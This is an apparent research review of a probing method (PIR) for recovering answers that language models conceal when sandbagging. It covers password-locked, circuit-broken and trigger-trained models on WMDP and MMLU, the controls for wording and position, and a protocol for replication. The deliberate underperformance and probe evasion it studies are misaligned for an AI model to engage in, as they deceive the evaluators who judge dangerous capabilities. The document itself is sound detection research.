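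The divergence detector works poorly on lists made from the model's own answers. According to Dingeto, this is because such a list always contains some candidate that the model seems to recognise, even if it doesn't know the correct one. For these questions, the flag is peak recognition, the highest score on the list, which is low when the model recognises none of the candidates.

This removes some of the protection of comparing options within a question. If something about a question added (10, 10) to every span in the two-number example, the divergence score would stay the same but the peak would rise by 20. A question could then look well known because of its topic or wording. The human test was designed to avoid a similar problem, that of comparing one suspect's sweating with another's.

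The procedure also depends on the correct answer being among the candidates, and Gekhman and colleagues found that repeated sampling doesn't always produce it. An evaluator without the password may face the same problem with a model that conceals well. Adding plausible answers by hand would help, but the evaluator would need some idea of what the model might know. An evaluator with the password can see the answer without the probe.

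### Is the method really reference-free?

Dingeto calls PIR "reference-free" because it needs no separately trained honest model and no outside collection of statements labelled true or false. It does still need an answer key, because the recognition direction comes from questions the model answered correctly. This adds little work, since multiple-choice tests already have a key and ten questions are enough to fit the direction.

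The honest run is harder to guarantee, because an evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging can't assume that it answers honestly during calibration. The evaluator could instead fit w on a harmless subject such as history, where a model has less reason to get questions wrong on purpose, and then apply it to virology. Dingeto found that a direction fitted on one set of questions works almost as well on others. When he fitted it on MMLU, a broad academic test, it reached 0.803 on WMDP, a set of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This wouldn't help with a model that underperforms on everything. The divergence detector, as Dingeto tested it, also still uses the earlier checkpoint, which is a reference model in the ordinary sense even though nobody has to train it specially.

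Dingeto also describes a way to find the direction without labels. The evaluator subtracts each question's average option span from its individual option spans, pools the results from many questions, and finds their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. If the biggest difference between options is that the model treats one of them as correct, this component should point roughly the same way as w. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) had already found truth directions in a similar way, from pairs of contradictory statements.

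The label-free direction came close to the ordinary one:

| Question set | Fitted with labels | Label-free |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.825 | 0.812 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.898 | 0.889 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | 0.854 | 0.788 |

However, Dingeto used labels to choose the component. Principal component analysis produces a series of directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them, and the first one may not concern correctness. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how a prominent but irrelevant feature can mislead this kind of probe. In the Canberra question, that feature might be fame. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extracted a truthfulness signal without labels, but they too used labels to identify its layer and direction.

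A component has no fixed sign either. The directions (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) lie on the same line, but the second would make C the recognised answer in the example instead of B. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that Burns and colleagues proposed a way to choose the sign in their own method without labels. For PIR, it would be simpler to use a few questions with known answers, which could also help to pick the component.

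## How often does it recover an answer that a model is hiding?

PIR usually picks out the correct option even when a model gives a different answer. Dingeto instructed eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. Recognition accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models didn't know. Dingeto also tested models trained to hide what they know, including two that other researchers had built.

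### Which questions count

Three of the four question sets are multiple-choice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) describe these three in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. MMLU tests world knowledge and problem solving across the sciences, humanities and social sciences, and ARC-Challenge tests grade-school science. WMDP tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cybercrime, so it is the closest of the three to the tests that safety decisions depend on. The fourth set, TriviaQA, contains general-knowledge questions without answer options.

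A multiple-choice question counts as concealed if the model answers it correctly in all four rotations in the honest condition but gets it wrong when an instruction or its training pushes it to hide the answer.

Requiring a correct answer in all four rotations favours facts that the model knows reliably. If a model had a 90 percent chance of answering correctly in each rotation, independently, it would pass all four about 66 percent of the time. With a 60 percent chance, it would pass about 13 percent of the time. Dingeto discards questions that the model answers inconsistently, so the results compare answers the model knows well with answers it doesn't know. This leaves out half-remembered facts, and a model's knowledge of a difficult, hazardous subject could easily include many of them.

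### Models instructed to answer wrongly

The simplest way to make a model hide an answer is to tell it to in the prompt. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, and the model gives the correct answer again when the instruction is removed, so there is little doubt that it still knows the answer.

The accuracy figures include some lucky picks. As a rough correction, suppose that PIR truly recognises the answer on a share s of the questions and does no better on the rest than it does on unknown questions. If a is the recognition accuracy and b is the unknown-item baseline, then

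a = s + (1 − s) × b, so s = (a − b)/(1 − b)

Even the most pessimistic pairing, the lowest accuracy with the highest baseline, gives (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.50, which means PIR would recover about half of the hidden answers. Pairing the highest accuracy with the lowest baseline gives 0.82.

Dingeto used Gemma-2-9B for most of the other tests. It scored near the top of the range, so results from it alone may be somewhat better than PIR would achieve on a typical model.

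An instruction to answer wrongly may also be an easy case for PIR, because a model has to work out which option is correct to avoid it reliably. A model that hid its knowledge by always choosing option A wouldn't need to evaluate the options, so its hidden states might contain less information about the correct answer.

Work on honest models suggests how the answer could change while recognition stays intact. Wong and colleagues trained probes to predict which option a model would choose. The probes could detect the chosen option's position in the list right after the last option, but they could detect the letter the model would output only shortly before it answered. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the option texts, the early signal still indicated the right text, and the late signal indicated its new letter.

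This suggests that a model first selects an option and then converts it into a letter. If an instruction to answer wrongly mainly affects the second step, the correct option would still be distinguishable at the point where PIR measures. Wong and colleagues didn't test models that were hiding anything, so this is only a possible explanation of Dingeto's results.

### Models trained to underperform

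Training a model to hide its knowledge is a harder test for PIR than instructing it to do so, because training changes the weights and could also change the hidden states at the options. Dingeto trained one model to answer correctly when a trigger appears in the prompt and to underperform otherwise. Without the trigger, PIR still picked the correct option with 0.85 accuracy, compared with a baseline of 0.30.

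Dingeto also reanalysed a sandbagging run on WMDP, using separate questions to choose the layer and to compute the final score. Recognition accuracy was 0.891, against a baseline of 0.360. The matching honest control scored 0.881, so hiding the answers made them no harder for PIR to find in that test.

PIR did less well on a second sandbagger, which Dingeto trained to underperform in a more natural way. On the questions this model concealed, recognition accuracy was only 0.63. The main results by type of concealment are:

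| How the model came to hide its answers | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt (eight models) | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Training, with a trigger that restores the answers | 0.85 |
| Training, more natural underperformance | 0.63 |
| Outside password-locked model | 0.93 |
| Outside circuit-broken model | 0.90 |

Dingeto's own summary gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 across the forms of concealment, which leaves out the 0.63.

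The lower score has several possible explanations. A model that underperforms selectively may mostly hide answers it knows less firmly, which would also be harder for PIR to recover. Its training may have altered the hidden states more than the simple trigger did. Or it may sometimes produce a wrong answer without first working out the right one. If PIR misses only the answers the model knows less firmly, it would still find most of what the model knows well. But if natural sandbagging weakens the signal itself, the better results from artificial test models are too optimistic.

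An accuracy of 0.63 is still far above the 0.30 baseline expected if the model did not know the answers. The correction above implies that PIR truly recognises about 47 percent of the concealed answers, so it is too unreliable to settle any single question. Over 100 questions, though, PIR would pick about 63 correct options for a model hiding its answers and about 30 for one that did not know them, and each count would typically vary by about five. PIR can therefore give strong evidence that a model knows a subject even when it often misses individual answers.

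### Two models that other researchers built

A detector may happen to suit the models it is tested on if the same person built both. Dingeto therefore also tested the detector on a password-locked model and a circuit-broken model that Felix Hofstätter and colleagues had released with *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a comparison of methods for drawing out hidden abilities.

The training that locked the model in the Canberra example is called password-locking. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied how such a lock works inside a model. To get a direction, they subtracted the average hidden state in the locked condition from the average in the unlocked condition. They then shifted the locked model's hidden states along this direction to match their position in the unlocked condition.

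In one small model, the locked state was at −28 along the direction and the unlocked state was at 68. As the researchers raised the value from −28, accuracy stayed low until near 31, roughly 60 percent of the way to the unlocked state, and then rose sharply. The edit contained no information about individual questions, so the recovered answers must have come from the model.

Le and colleagues also tried the method on password-locked models from Hofstätter's release. It recovered 94 and 99 percent of the lost accuracy in two Mistral models, but only 44 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Much of the locked knowledge is therefore still in the models, but one simple edit doesn't always recover all of it.

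On the password-locked model, PIR's recognition accuracy was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 0.97. The baseline was about 0.30.

Circuit-breaking adds training to make the model's hidden states, as well as its output, differ when the password is absent. Hofstätter and colleagues applied it on top of a password lock to make the hidden ability harder to draw out.

The probe often succeeds. Niyigaba and colleagues tested the released Mistral models with prompts that included five correctly answered examples. The password-locked models scored 51 and 58 percent, but the circuit-broken ones scored only 27 and 28 percent, little better than guessing among four options. When the reply was started with a phrase that committed the model to giving the correct answer, one circuit-broken model scored 61 percent and the other 25 percent. Le and colleagues found that their edits couldn't restore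 coherent text from a circuit-broken model, because the model disrupts its hidden states again at every step.

PIR still scored 0.90 on the circuit-broken model, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.93. This may be Dingeto's most surprising result, since circuit-breaking alters the hidden states that PIR measures. The score may be high because circuit-breaking shifts the hidden states of all four options in about the same way, so the shift cancels when PIR compares them.

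Both outside models scored higher than Dingeto's triggered sandbagger, but they may not have been worse at hiding. The models differ in more than their training, and differences in the questions could account for a gap of this size. If the intervals are the usual 95 percent intervals, their width is about what 200 questions would produce. They allow for chance in which questions Dingeto used, but not for how much the result would change if someone trained the test model again.

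### Using one direction on different questions

Using a recognition direction fitted on another subject, as an evaluator might have to do for virology, reduces accuracy only slightly. When Dingeto applied a direction to a new question set without refitting it, its accuracy was within 0.01 to 0.05 of that of a direction fitted on that set.

The direction fitted on WMDP scored 0.815 on MMLU and 0.900 on ARC, close to the 0.825 and 0.898 scored by directions fitted on those two sets. If PIR were mainly detecting something specific to questions about weapons, it should have done much worse on school science.

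A direction found using an earlier checkpoint and a different set of questions picked out 82 percent of the answers that a sandbagging Gemma-2-9B was concealing. On questions the model didn't know, the direction picked the correct option only 21 percent of the time.

However, MMLU, ARC and WMDP all consist of questions followed by a short list of options. Good transfer among them doesn't show that the direction would work as well for a long laboratory protocol or a piece of code, where there may be no single correct option to recognise.

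Probes for lying often transfer less well. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A standard probe, trained on statements a model made when instructed to be honest or deceptive, had an AUC of 0.12 on these denials in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This transfer was probably harder than PIR's, because the probe had to recognise a new kind of lie, while PIR only had to recognise correct options on new topics.

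### When the model writes its own answers

For TriviaQA, Dingeto built each list of candidate answers from the model's own attempts and had PIR choose among them. He compared PIR with two simpler methods. The text-only baseline guesses the correct candidate from its wording, without using the tested model's hidden states. Self-consistency picks the answer that the model gives most often.

| Model | PIR | Text-only baseline | Self-consistency |
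|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Trained sandbagger | 0.74 | 0.68 | not applicable |

On the honest model, PIR beat both alternatives by a wide margin. This means the hidden states sometimes favour the correct answer even when the model more often gives a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar with their trained probe.

The sandbagger's score of 0.74 is slightly higher, but it is weaker evidence of recognition because the text-only baseline scored 0.68 on the same task. Most of PIR's success could therefore come from the wording of the candidates. Suppose the question is "Who was Australia's first prime minister?" and the candidates are Edmund Barton and Winston Churchill. Someone who had never heard of Barton could still rule out Churchill. A probe could likewise favour Barton because the name fits a question about Australian politics, even if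 the model doesn't know he was first.

Dingeto gives a similar explanation, that on factual questions the correct answer is also the candidate most relevant to the question. The sandbagger may make this worse. The text-only baseline scored 14 percentage points higher on the sandbagger's candidates than on the honest model's, perhaps because the sandbagger's wrong answers were less plausible. The human test depends on good distractors, but here the model being tested writes them.

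A gap of six points could also be partly due to chance. With 200 questions, for example, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about three points. Even if the gap is real, it shows only that PIR detects something this baseline misses, and a better text-only method might match PIR's accuracy.

Other research shows that a text-only baseline can outperform a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. They compared a probe on the hidden states with a method that used only ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. When strong language models judged which answers were correct, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 or 0.970 for a four-billion-parameter model, depending on how strict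 the standard was. The probe had an AUC of 0.818 or 0.837.

The explanation was that the models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment can't demonstrate knowledge in the hidden states, though they don't rule out that it exists. TriviaQA answers are mostly short names, so completeness should matter less there. But whenever a model writes the candidate answers, it is unclear how well someone could have judged them from the text alone.

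Dingeto therefore bases the claim about free-form answers on the peak-recognition detector, which uses the highest score on each list, rather than on how often PIR picks the right candidate. The detector distinguished answers the trained sandbagger was concealing from answers it didn't know with an AUC of 0.776. A baseline that used only the model's behaviour scored 0.123 lower (interval for the difference 0.052 to 0.195).

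This is better evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, some free-form questions labelled unknown may really be known, because a model can know a name that never comes up in its attempts. Such mislabelling would make the comparison less reliable. Second, differences in how well the listed answers fit the question could raise the detector's score. The list for a concealed question includes the correct answer, which tends to fit well, while the list for an unknown question may contain only poor guesses. A text-only version of the same detector would show how much of the 0.776 comes from this difference.

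### How far the results reach

All of these PIR results come from one paper. Dingeto ran each experiment on a single A100 graphics processor, so the models tested were much smaller than the flagship systems that most need testing for dangerous capabilities. Several of the test models come from a single training run, and another run with a different random seed might produce a model that hides its answers differently. The free-form detector's result comes from one model and one kind of question.

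As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Dingeto says he will release the code and analysis scripts. The two outside test models are already public, so another team could check the scores of 0.93 and 0.90 without training a sandbagger. The paper also withdraws an earlier claim about a model trained to evade the probe, after stricter cross-validation showed that the result was an artefact.

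The closest evidence from a larger model is mixed. Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction that shows whether a model knows the answer to a question, rather than which option it recognises. They used 60 questions that a 70-billion-parameter model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They followed every question with the same scripted reply, in which the model denied knowing the answer, and then compared the model's average hidden states for the two groups.

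Al Zami and colleagues tested this method on four models, rebuilding the direction for each. It separated false denials from identically worded honest ones on two models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. This supports the idea that hidden states can reveal knowledge a model denies having, but it also suggests that success on a few models doesn't guarantee success on another.

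The test models may also be a problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie don't hold the belief they are supposed to be hiding. When a detector fails on such a model, there may have been nothing to detect, and when it succeeds, it may have found a side effect of the training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new test models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. Al Zami and colleagues report that detectors based on hidden states did much worse on these models.

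This objection applies less to Dingeto's test models, because the trigger or password brings the correct answers back, which shows that the models still have the knowledge. But a model that learned to sandbag during ordinary training would have no known password, and its way of hiding answers might be closer to that of the more natural test model, on which PIR scored 0.63, than to that of the locked models.

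## What controls are needed to show that the signal is recognition?

If PIR picks the correct option 85 percent of the time, something in the hidden states must distinguish that option from its distractors, but it may not be recognition. PIR could be detecting the answer the model is about to give, a clue in the wording, or the option's place in the list. The analyst could also have fitted the direction to noise. These explanations predict different results, so an evaluator can test them one at a time.

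### Reading the output and reversing it

Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer every question wrongly, then asks whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. A probe could be right every time by detecting which city the model is about to output and picking the other one, without detecting anything about which city is the capital.

Dingeto found that this shortcut can produce very high scores. On a task with two options, a probe fitted and tested on the same kind of trial scored 0.985. When he fitted the probe on trials where the model answered honestly and tested it on trials where the model concealed the answer, its score fell to chance.

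The change of trial exposes the trick because an honest model outputs the correct option. A probe that relies on the output would learn from honest trials to pick whatever the model outputs, which is the wrong choice once the model starts concealing. A probe that detects the correct option can use the same rule in both cases. (A probe that followed the output perfectly would score zero on concealed answers, so the one that fell to chance probably had no clear signal of either kind.)

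Using four options also keeps a probe from finding the answer just by ruling out the model's output. If the model wrongly outputs "Sydney", Canberra, Melbourne and Perth remain, so a probe that only avoids the output would score about 1/3. Because the output is always wrong on concealed questions, 1/3 is a fairer baseline for them than 1/4.

PIR uses both safeguards and still scores 0.70 to 0.87 on the eight models that Dingeto instructed to answer wrongly. A control that looked for the option the model would output scored highly on every model, so that wrong option was detectable. But PIR did not recover it as the recognised answer in any of them.

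A probe fitted only on honest trials can easily fail this test. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model sees a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true value is also the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either. On a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie to rivals, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials.

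When Jayabahu added rival trials to the fit, a new probe scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the value could still be read from them. The earlier low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. However, the new probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the value, so the model may simply have kept a copy of it.

PIR's direction also comes only from honest trials. Its high scores on concealed answers show that it does not follow the output, but a low score on a new model would be ambiguous. The evaluator should therefore count how often the recognised answer matches the output. If it nearly always does, the direction is probably following the output, and the low score is weak evidence about what the model knows.

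When a model is honest, its correct answers tend to share other properties, such as being the most likely answer and following the instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on cases where these properties do not occur together. One task was to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, with "(13)" and "[11]" as the candidates. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all but one of the earlier probes usually favoured the wrong answer that followed the instructions.

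PIR has passed a similar test. When the prompt tells a model to answer wrongly, the correct option breaks the instruction, and PIR still picks it. This test doesn't settle whether PIR tracks the truth or only the model's own judgement.

### Clues in the wording

People who write test questions may give away the correct option, for example by making it longer or more carefully qualified. To check for this, Dingeto used a text-only baseline on the answers that his triggered sandbagger was concealing. The baseline picked the correct option 30 percent of the time, while PIR, using a direction from the earlier checkpoint, picked it 82 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that wording doesn't explain PIR's result, provided the baseline is good at finding such clues.

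A better guesser might score above 30 percent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose among the options without seeing the questions. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, the test that Dingeto used for this sandbagger.

The problem may be worse on WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, reports that three models all correctly answered the same 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions (32 percent) without seeing the questions. Three models guessing independently would all be right on less than 2 percent.

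Dingeto's own results also suggest that wording helps more on WMDP. Here are the AUCs for telling concealed answers from unknown ones:

| Test model | Questions | Wording alone | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered sandbagger | MMLU | 0.517 | 0.718 |
| Outside password-locked model | WMDP | 0.660 | 0.892 |
| Outside circuit-broken model | WMDP | 0.621 | 0.848 |

The models differ in other ways, and Dingeto combined several layers for the two outside models but used a single layer for his own. Still, PIR scores at least 0.2 higher than the wording does in every row, so wording could explain part of PIR's success on WMDP but probably not most of it.

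A stricter control keeps the options and changes the question. Villuri and colleagues used this control on a probe that classified whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Its AUC was 0.962 with the right premises and still 0.828 with premises from a different problem, which means much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. The wrong conclusions that were hardest to identify without the premises used the same words as the right ones but with the roles swapped. On these, a probe given only the conclusion scored 0.592, while one also given the premises scored 0.915.

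An evaluator could do the same with PIR by listing the four Australian cities under an unrelated question. If Canberra still scored highest, the direction would be detecting something about Canberra other than that it is the answer.

Evaluators can also write questions whose options contain no usable clue. For example, they can ask separately for the capitals of New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and Western Australia, and offer Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth as the options each time. Each city is correct once and wrong three times, so a method that ignores the question scores 25 percent on average.

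Villuri and colleagues used this idea in a second task, in which an ant walks around a grid and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position was the true end of some other walk. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of 0.500.

### An option's place in the list

Language models often favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models the MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of those Dingeto tested, varied by 6.6 percentage points. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 15.3 points, and it grew to 56.9 when the prompt included five answered examples. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 3.6 points.

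A model can therefore get a question right because the answer happens to sit in a favoured place. Dingeto's rule for known questions guards against this by requiring a correct answer in every rotation:

| Rotation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
| 2 | Perth | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
| 3 | Melbourne | Perth | Sydney | Canberra |
| 4 | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth | Sydney |

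Four rotations can do much of the work of all 24 possible orders. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, gives the reason. Suppose a model would give Canberra the probability p if position had no effect, and each position adds its own amount, δ, to the probability of whatever option sits there. The average over the four rotations is

p + (δ_A + δ_B + δ_C + δ_D)/4

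The four options' probabilities sum to 1 with or without the position effects, so the four δs sum to zero and the average is exactly p.

An evaluator could average PIR's scores over the rotations in the same way. Every option would then get the same total bonus from its positions, so the bonus wouldn't change the ranking. But rotation can't remove an effect that depends on an option's neighbours. In the table, for example, Canberra comes straight after Sydney in three of the four rotations.

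### Fitting the direction to noise

In Gemma-2-9B, the recognition direction has 3,584 numbers, and an evaluator may fit it on only 100 questions. If the evaluator then tests the direction on the same questions, it can look accurate even if the model recognizes none of the correct answers.

Call question i's difference between the correct option's span and the average distractor span d_i. The direction w averages these differences over all n questions, including question i itself. The correct option therefore beats the average distractor by

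d_i · w = |d_i|²/n + (1/n) × Σ (d_i · d_j), summed over the other questions j

The first term is always positive, because it compares the question with itself. If the differences were random, the rest would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the first term would typically be about six times larger (√(3584/100)). PIR would then seem to detect recognition of almost every answer. The effect is smaller in practice because real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer than 3,584 directions.

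Overlap between the fitting and test questions can still inflate a score enough to mislead. The result that Dingeto withdrew came from a model trained to evade the probe. A fixed direction appeared to score 0.681 on that model, but it scored only 0.367 once he kept the fitting and test questions separate.

The data for fitting and testing the probe have to be split by question, not just by prompt. Otherwise, one rotation of the Canberra question could be used to fit the probe and another to test it. Treating related prompts as independent also makes results look more precise than they are. If an evaluator tests 100 questions in four rotations each, and the rotations always agree, counting them as 400 independent results makes the confidence interval half as wide as it should be. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole groups of related problems to compute their intervals.

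The evaluator should also choose the layer using only the questions used to fit the probe, although this may barely change a strong result. When Villuri and colleagues did this, they selected the same layer in all 30 folds, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.001.

Dingeto also ran a permutation test that accounts for the luck in picking the best of many layers. One way to do such a test is to pick a random option in each question, label it correct, refit the direction at every layer, and record only the best layer's accuracy. Repeating this many times shows how well the best layer does by chance. The p-value is the share of these scrambled runs that score at least as high as the real one.

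A low p-value from a test that scrambles the labels rules out luck but none of the other explanations, because scrambling also breaks any link between the correct answer and its wording or position. A probe that measured only the length of the options could therefore pass the test if the correct ones tended to be longer.

### The trouble with the unknown-item baseline

The unknown-item baseline doesn't necessarily control for wording, because a probe that relies on clues in the options may not find the same clues in questions the model doesn't know. This concern comes from reasoning about the design, and no experiment has shown that it affects PIR.

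Suppose a model knows none of the answers on a test of 1,000 questions and always chooses the longest option, which is correct for 390 of the questions. The model gets those 390 right in every rotation, so they count as known, and the other 610 count as unknown. A probe that measured only length would pick the correct option in all 390 known questions and none of the unknown ones, which would look like perfect recognition.

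This happens because the model's own answers determine how each question is grouped. A question can count as known if a clue leads the model to the right answer, and it counts as unknown if the clue misleads the model. Any probe that tracks the option the model tends to choose will score near or below chance on the unknown questions, because the model usually gets them wrong. Dingeto's baseline of 0.21, found with a direction from an earlier checkpoint, fits this pattern.

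Partly known answers could shift the baseline in the opposite direction. Dingeto counts a question as unknown if the model misses it in even one rotation, so the unknown group could include questions the model gets right in three of the four rotations. He also says his rule discards questions the model doesn't answer robustly, so it is unclear how many of these remain.

The better control for wording is to run the text-only baseline on the same known questions as PIR. In the imaginary test, a text-only method that chose the longest option would score 100 percent on those questions, showing that wording alone is enough to pick the answers. Dingeto's text-only score of 0.30 on concealed answers is therefore much better evidence against wording clues than a low baseline on unknown items.

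The choice of baseline also affects the estimated share of answers that PIR truly recognises. With an accuracy of 0.85 and a lucky-pick rate of 0.30, the earlier correction gives 79 percent. If wording raised the lucky-pick rate to 0.39, the estimate would fall only to 75 percent. The lucky-pick rate could be even higher, because questions with helpful clues may be overrepresented among the known questions.

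An evaluator could get a cleaner baseline by asking about events after the model's training data ends. The model can't know these answers, but the options may still contain clues, so PIR's accuracy would show roughly how much the clues help. *Deep Ignorance* instead drops the questions that models can answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 of the WMDP biology questions.

### Does the model use the direction?

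A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. To test whether the recognition direction does, Dingeto took questions the model knew, chose a wrong option and added the direction to the hidden states at that option's tokens:

x → x + α × w

The number α sets the strength of the change. If later layers use this direction to identify the correct option, the wrong option should now resemble a correct one, and the model should sometimes choose it.

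| What Dingeto added at the wrong option | Chance that the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Recognition direction, Gemma-2-9B | 0.189 |
| 150 matched random directions, Gemma-2-9B | 0.005 |
| Output direction for the option's letter, Gemma-2-9B | 0.000 |
| Recognition direction, Phi-4 | 0.122 |

The confidence interval for the first figure is 0.126 to 0.274, and the effect grew as α increased. The output direction, which pushes a model towards producing a particular letter, had no effect at these tokens and is almost at right angles to the recognition direction. So the recognition direction changes something the model uses before it settles on a letter, rather than just pushing it to output "B".

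The effect is modest, since Gemma-2-9B chose the altered option less than one time in five. But the size of the effect doesn't measure how well a direction distinguishes true from false. In one experiment in Jayabahu, the direction that did this better had the weaker effect on the model's answers.

Random directions are also a weak comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly everything the model represents. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction meant to make a model less sycophantic with several kinds of control, adjusting their strengths so that each disturbed unrelated text equally. The real direction had an effect of 4.23. The strongest 5 percent of random directions had effects of at least 2.35, but this threshold rose to 3.84 for random combinations of the eight directions along which hidden states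 varied most.

The toughest controls came from the same examples as the real direction, with the sign of each example's difference flipped at random before averaging. Their top 5 percent started at 4.12, and the real direction failed the strict test against them. An evaluator could build the same control for PIR from the differences d_i. But Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of these flipped directions pointed largely the same way as the real one, with a cosine of at least 0.5, so the evaluator should report the overlap.

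Steering could also work by confusing the model. If the added numbers made it answer at random, it would choose the altered option 25 percent of the time, which is more than Dingeto's 18.9 percent. The random directions count against this explanation, but they may have disturbed the model less. Counting how often the model switches to each of the other two wrong options would help test this, because confusion would spread the errors over all three wrong options, rather than concentrating them on the altered one as a specific effect would.

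The evaluator should also fix the layer and strength before the final test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose settings that changed a model's behaviour but lowered its scores on general benchmarks by at most one percentage point. Only 37.5 percent of those settings still met both requirements on new data.

Even a clean steering result would show only that the model can use the direction, not that the direction is necessary. Dingeto removed a direction, with a control matched for variance, and says this did not establish necessity.

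Removing one direction is a poor test of whether the model needs the information stored there. Suppose the hidden state records whether an option is correct in two places, as (1, 1) for correct and (0, 0) for wrong, and the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. The model's answers will get worse if it uses the first number and stay the same if it uses the second. The second number still holds the information in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

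*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. After a probe's direction was removed, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. A sounder method is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this eliminated 71 and 89 percent of the accuracy, while removing random directions eliminated less than 3 percent. A similar experiment could test whether a model depends on the information that PIR reads.

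### When the probe finds nothing

A low score could mean that there is nothing to find or that the probe isn't working. A positive control, which is a case where the probe ought to succeed, helps to separate the two. Dingeto reports one for each of these tests, in which he chose the layer on separate questions and didn't standardise the hidden states:

| Test | Recognition accuracy | Unknown-item baseline | p-value | Positive control |
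|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, told to answer wrongly | 0.420 | 0.200 | below 0.001 | 0.340 |
| Trained sandbagger | 0.891 | 0.360 | below 0.001 | 0.881 |
| Model after unlearning | 0.300 | 0.339 | 0.086 | 0.751 |

In the last row, PIR finds no clear sign of recognition, but the positive control of 0.751 shows that the method could detect it. In the first row, which is a Gemma 3 test, the p-value is very low, but the positive control is only 0.340. If PIR had found nothing in that test, the result would have been very weak evidence that recognition was absent.

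The opposite check is to test the probe on problems where the model shouldn't be able to recognize the answer. When Villuri and colleagues made the ant's walk too long for their small model to follow, their probe's AUC was only 0.58.

A difference between two tests can also come from refitting the probe. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of a prompt telling it to deceive rivals. Probes refitted for each version had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, both probes were perfect on honest trials, but on trials with a rival the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. But a fixed direction did worse on a task where the model had to infer the value, scoring 0.282 while a refitted probe reached 1.000.

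### A protocol for replication

A sound replication could follow these steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the questions, the steering strength and the score that will count as success.
2. Use at least four options, balance their positions, and drop questions that the model can answer from the options alone.
3. Test every question in all rotations in the honest condition, and report half-known questions as a separate group.
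4. Fit the direction on honest trials and test it on concealed answers. Report how often the recognised answer matches the output.
5. Keep all versions of a question in the same fold, choose the layer within the fit, and run a permutation test that takes the best layer each time.
6. On the same concealed questions, run a trained text-only classifier, and run PIR again with the questions swapped.
7. Measure the baseline on questions the model can't know as well as on those it gets wrong.
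8. Run a positive control on the same model, with as many questions as the main test. If PIR fails there, draw no conclusion from a low score.
9. When comparing models, report both a fixed direction and a refitted one.
10. In the steering test, include sign-flipped directions and count switches to the other wrong options. To test necessity, remove directions until no linear probe beats chance.
11. Repeat the whole procedure on several test models trained with different random seeds.

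## Does the probe read the truth, or the model's own judgement?

PIR's recognition direction could be tracking which option is true, which option the model judges to be true, or something in the text that any language model would pick up, such as how well an option fits the topic. All three usually favour the same option on the questions an evaluator uses to fit the direction, because a question only counts as known if the model answers it correctly. The fit therefore can't show which one the direction tracks.

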